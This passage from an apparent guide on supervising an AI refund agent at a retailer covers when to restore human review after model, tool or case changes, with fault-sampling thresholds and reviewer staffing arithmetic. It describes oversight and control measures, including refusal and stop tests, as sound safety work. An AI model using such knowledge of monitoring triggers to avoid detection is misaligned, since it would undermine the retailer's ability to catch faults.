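The retailer also has to choose the 630 refunds in advance. If it instead waited for any run of 300 clean refunds, it would eventually get one by luck. With a true fault rate of 1%, the chance of such a run somewhere in 3,000 refunds is about 80%.

### When to restore review

Evidence about an agent applies only while the agent and its work stay roughly the same. These events should bring review back:

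| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model or a major change to the instructions | Repeat the labelled tests, then return every relaxed action to stage 1 |
| A new tool or a broader credential | Repeat the refusal and stop tests, and return the actions it affects to stage 1 |
| A change in the cases, such as a new product line or a new kind of fraud | Return the affected cases to stage 1 |
| A new automated reviewer or a new team of reviewers | Repeat the threshold test or the planted tests before relaxing anything further |
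| A serious loss, or too many faults in the weekly sample | Return to stage 1 at once and investigate afterwards |

A newer model can be better overall but worse at something the retailer relies on, as some models' scores on HiL-Bench suggest. To limit the extra work, the retailer can first give the new model 5% of conversations while the old one handles the rest.

Changes in the cases are harder to notice because nobody announces them. The retailer can track the average refund, the reasons customers give and the share of requests from new accounts, and investigate when one of these moves well outside its usual range.

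"Too many faults" also needs a number. If 0.5% of refunds are normally wrong, a weekly sample of 200 contains one fault on average. Four or more faults would occur by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year, so four is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate rose to 2%, the first week's sample would have a 57% chance of reaching that trigger.

Restoring review also requires people to do it. If the three reviewers were already handling 40 cases an hour, returning these refunds to stage 1 would add 12 more and raise the average wait from 1.3 minutes to 5.7. A retailer that cut its review team after relaxing review might have to slow its agents until it could train new reviewers.
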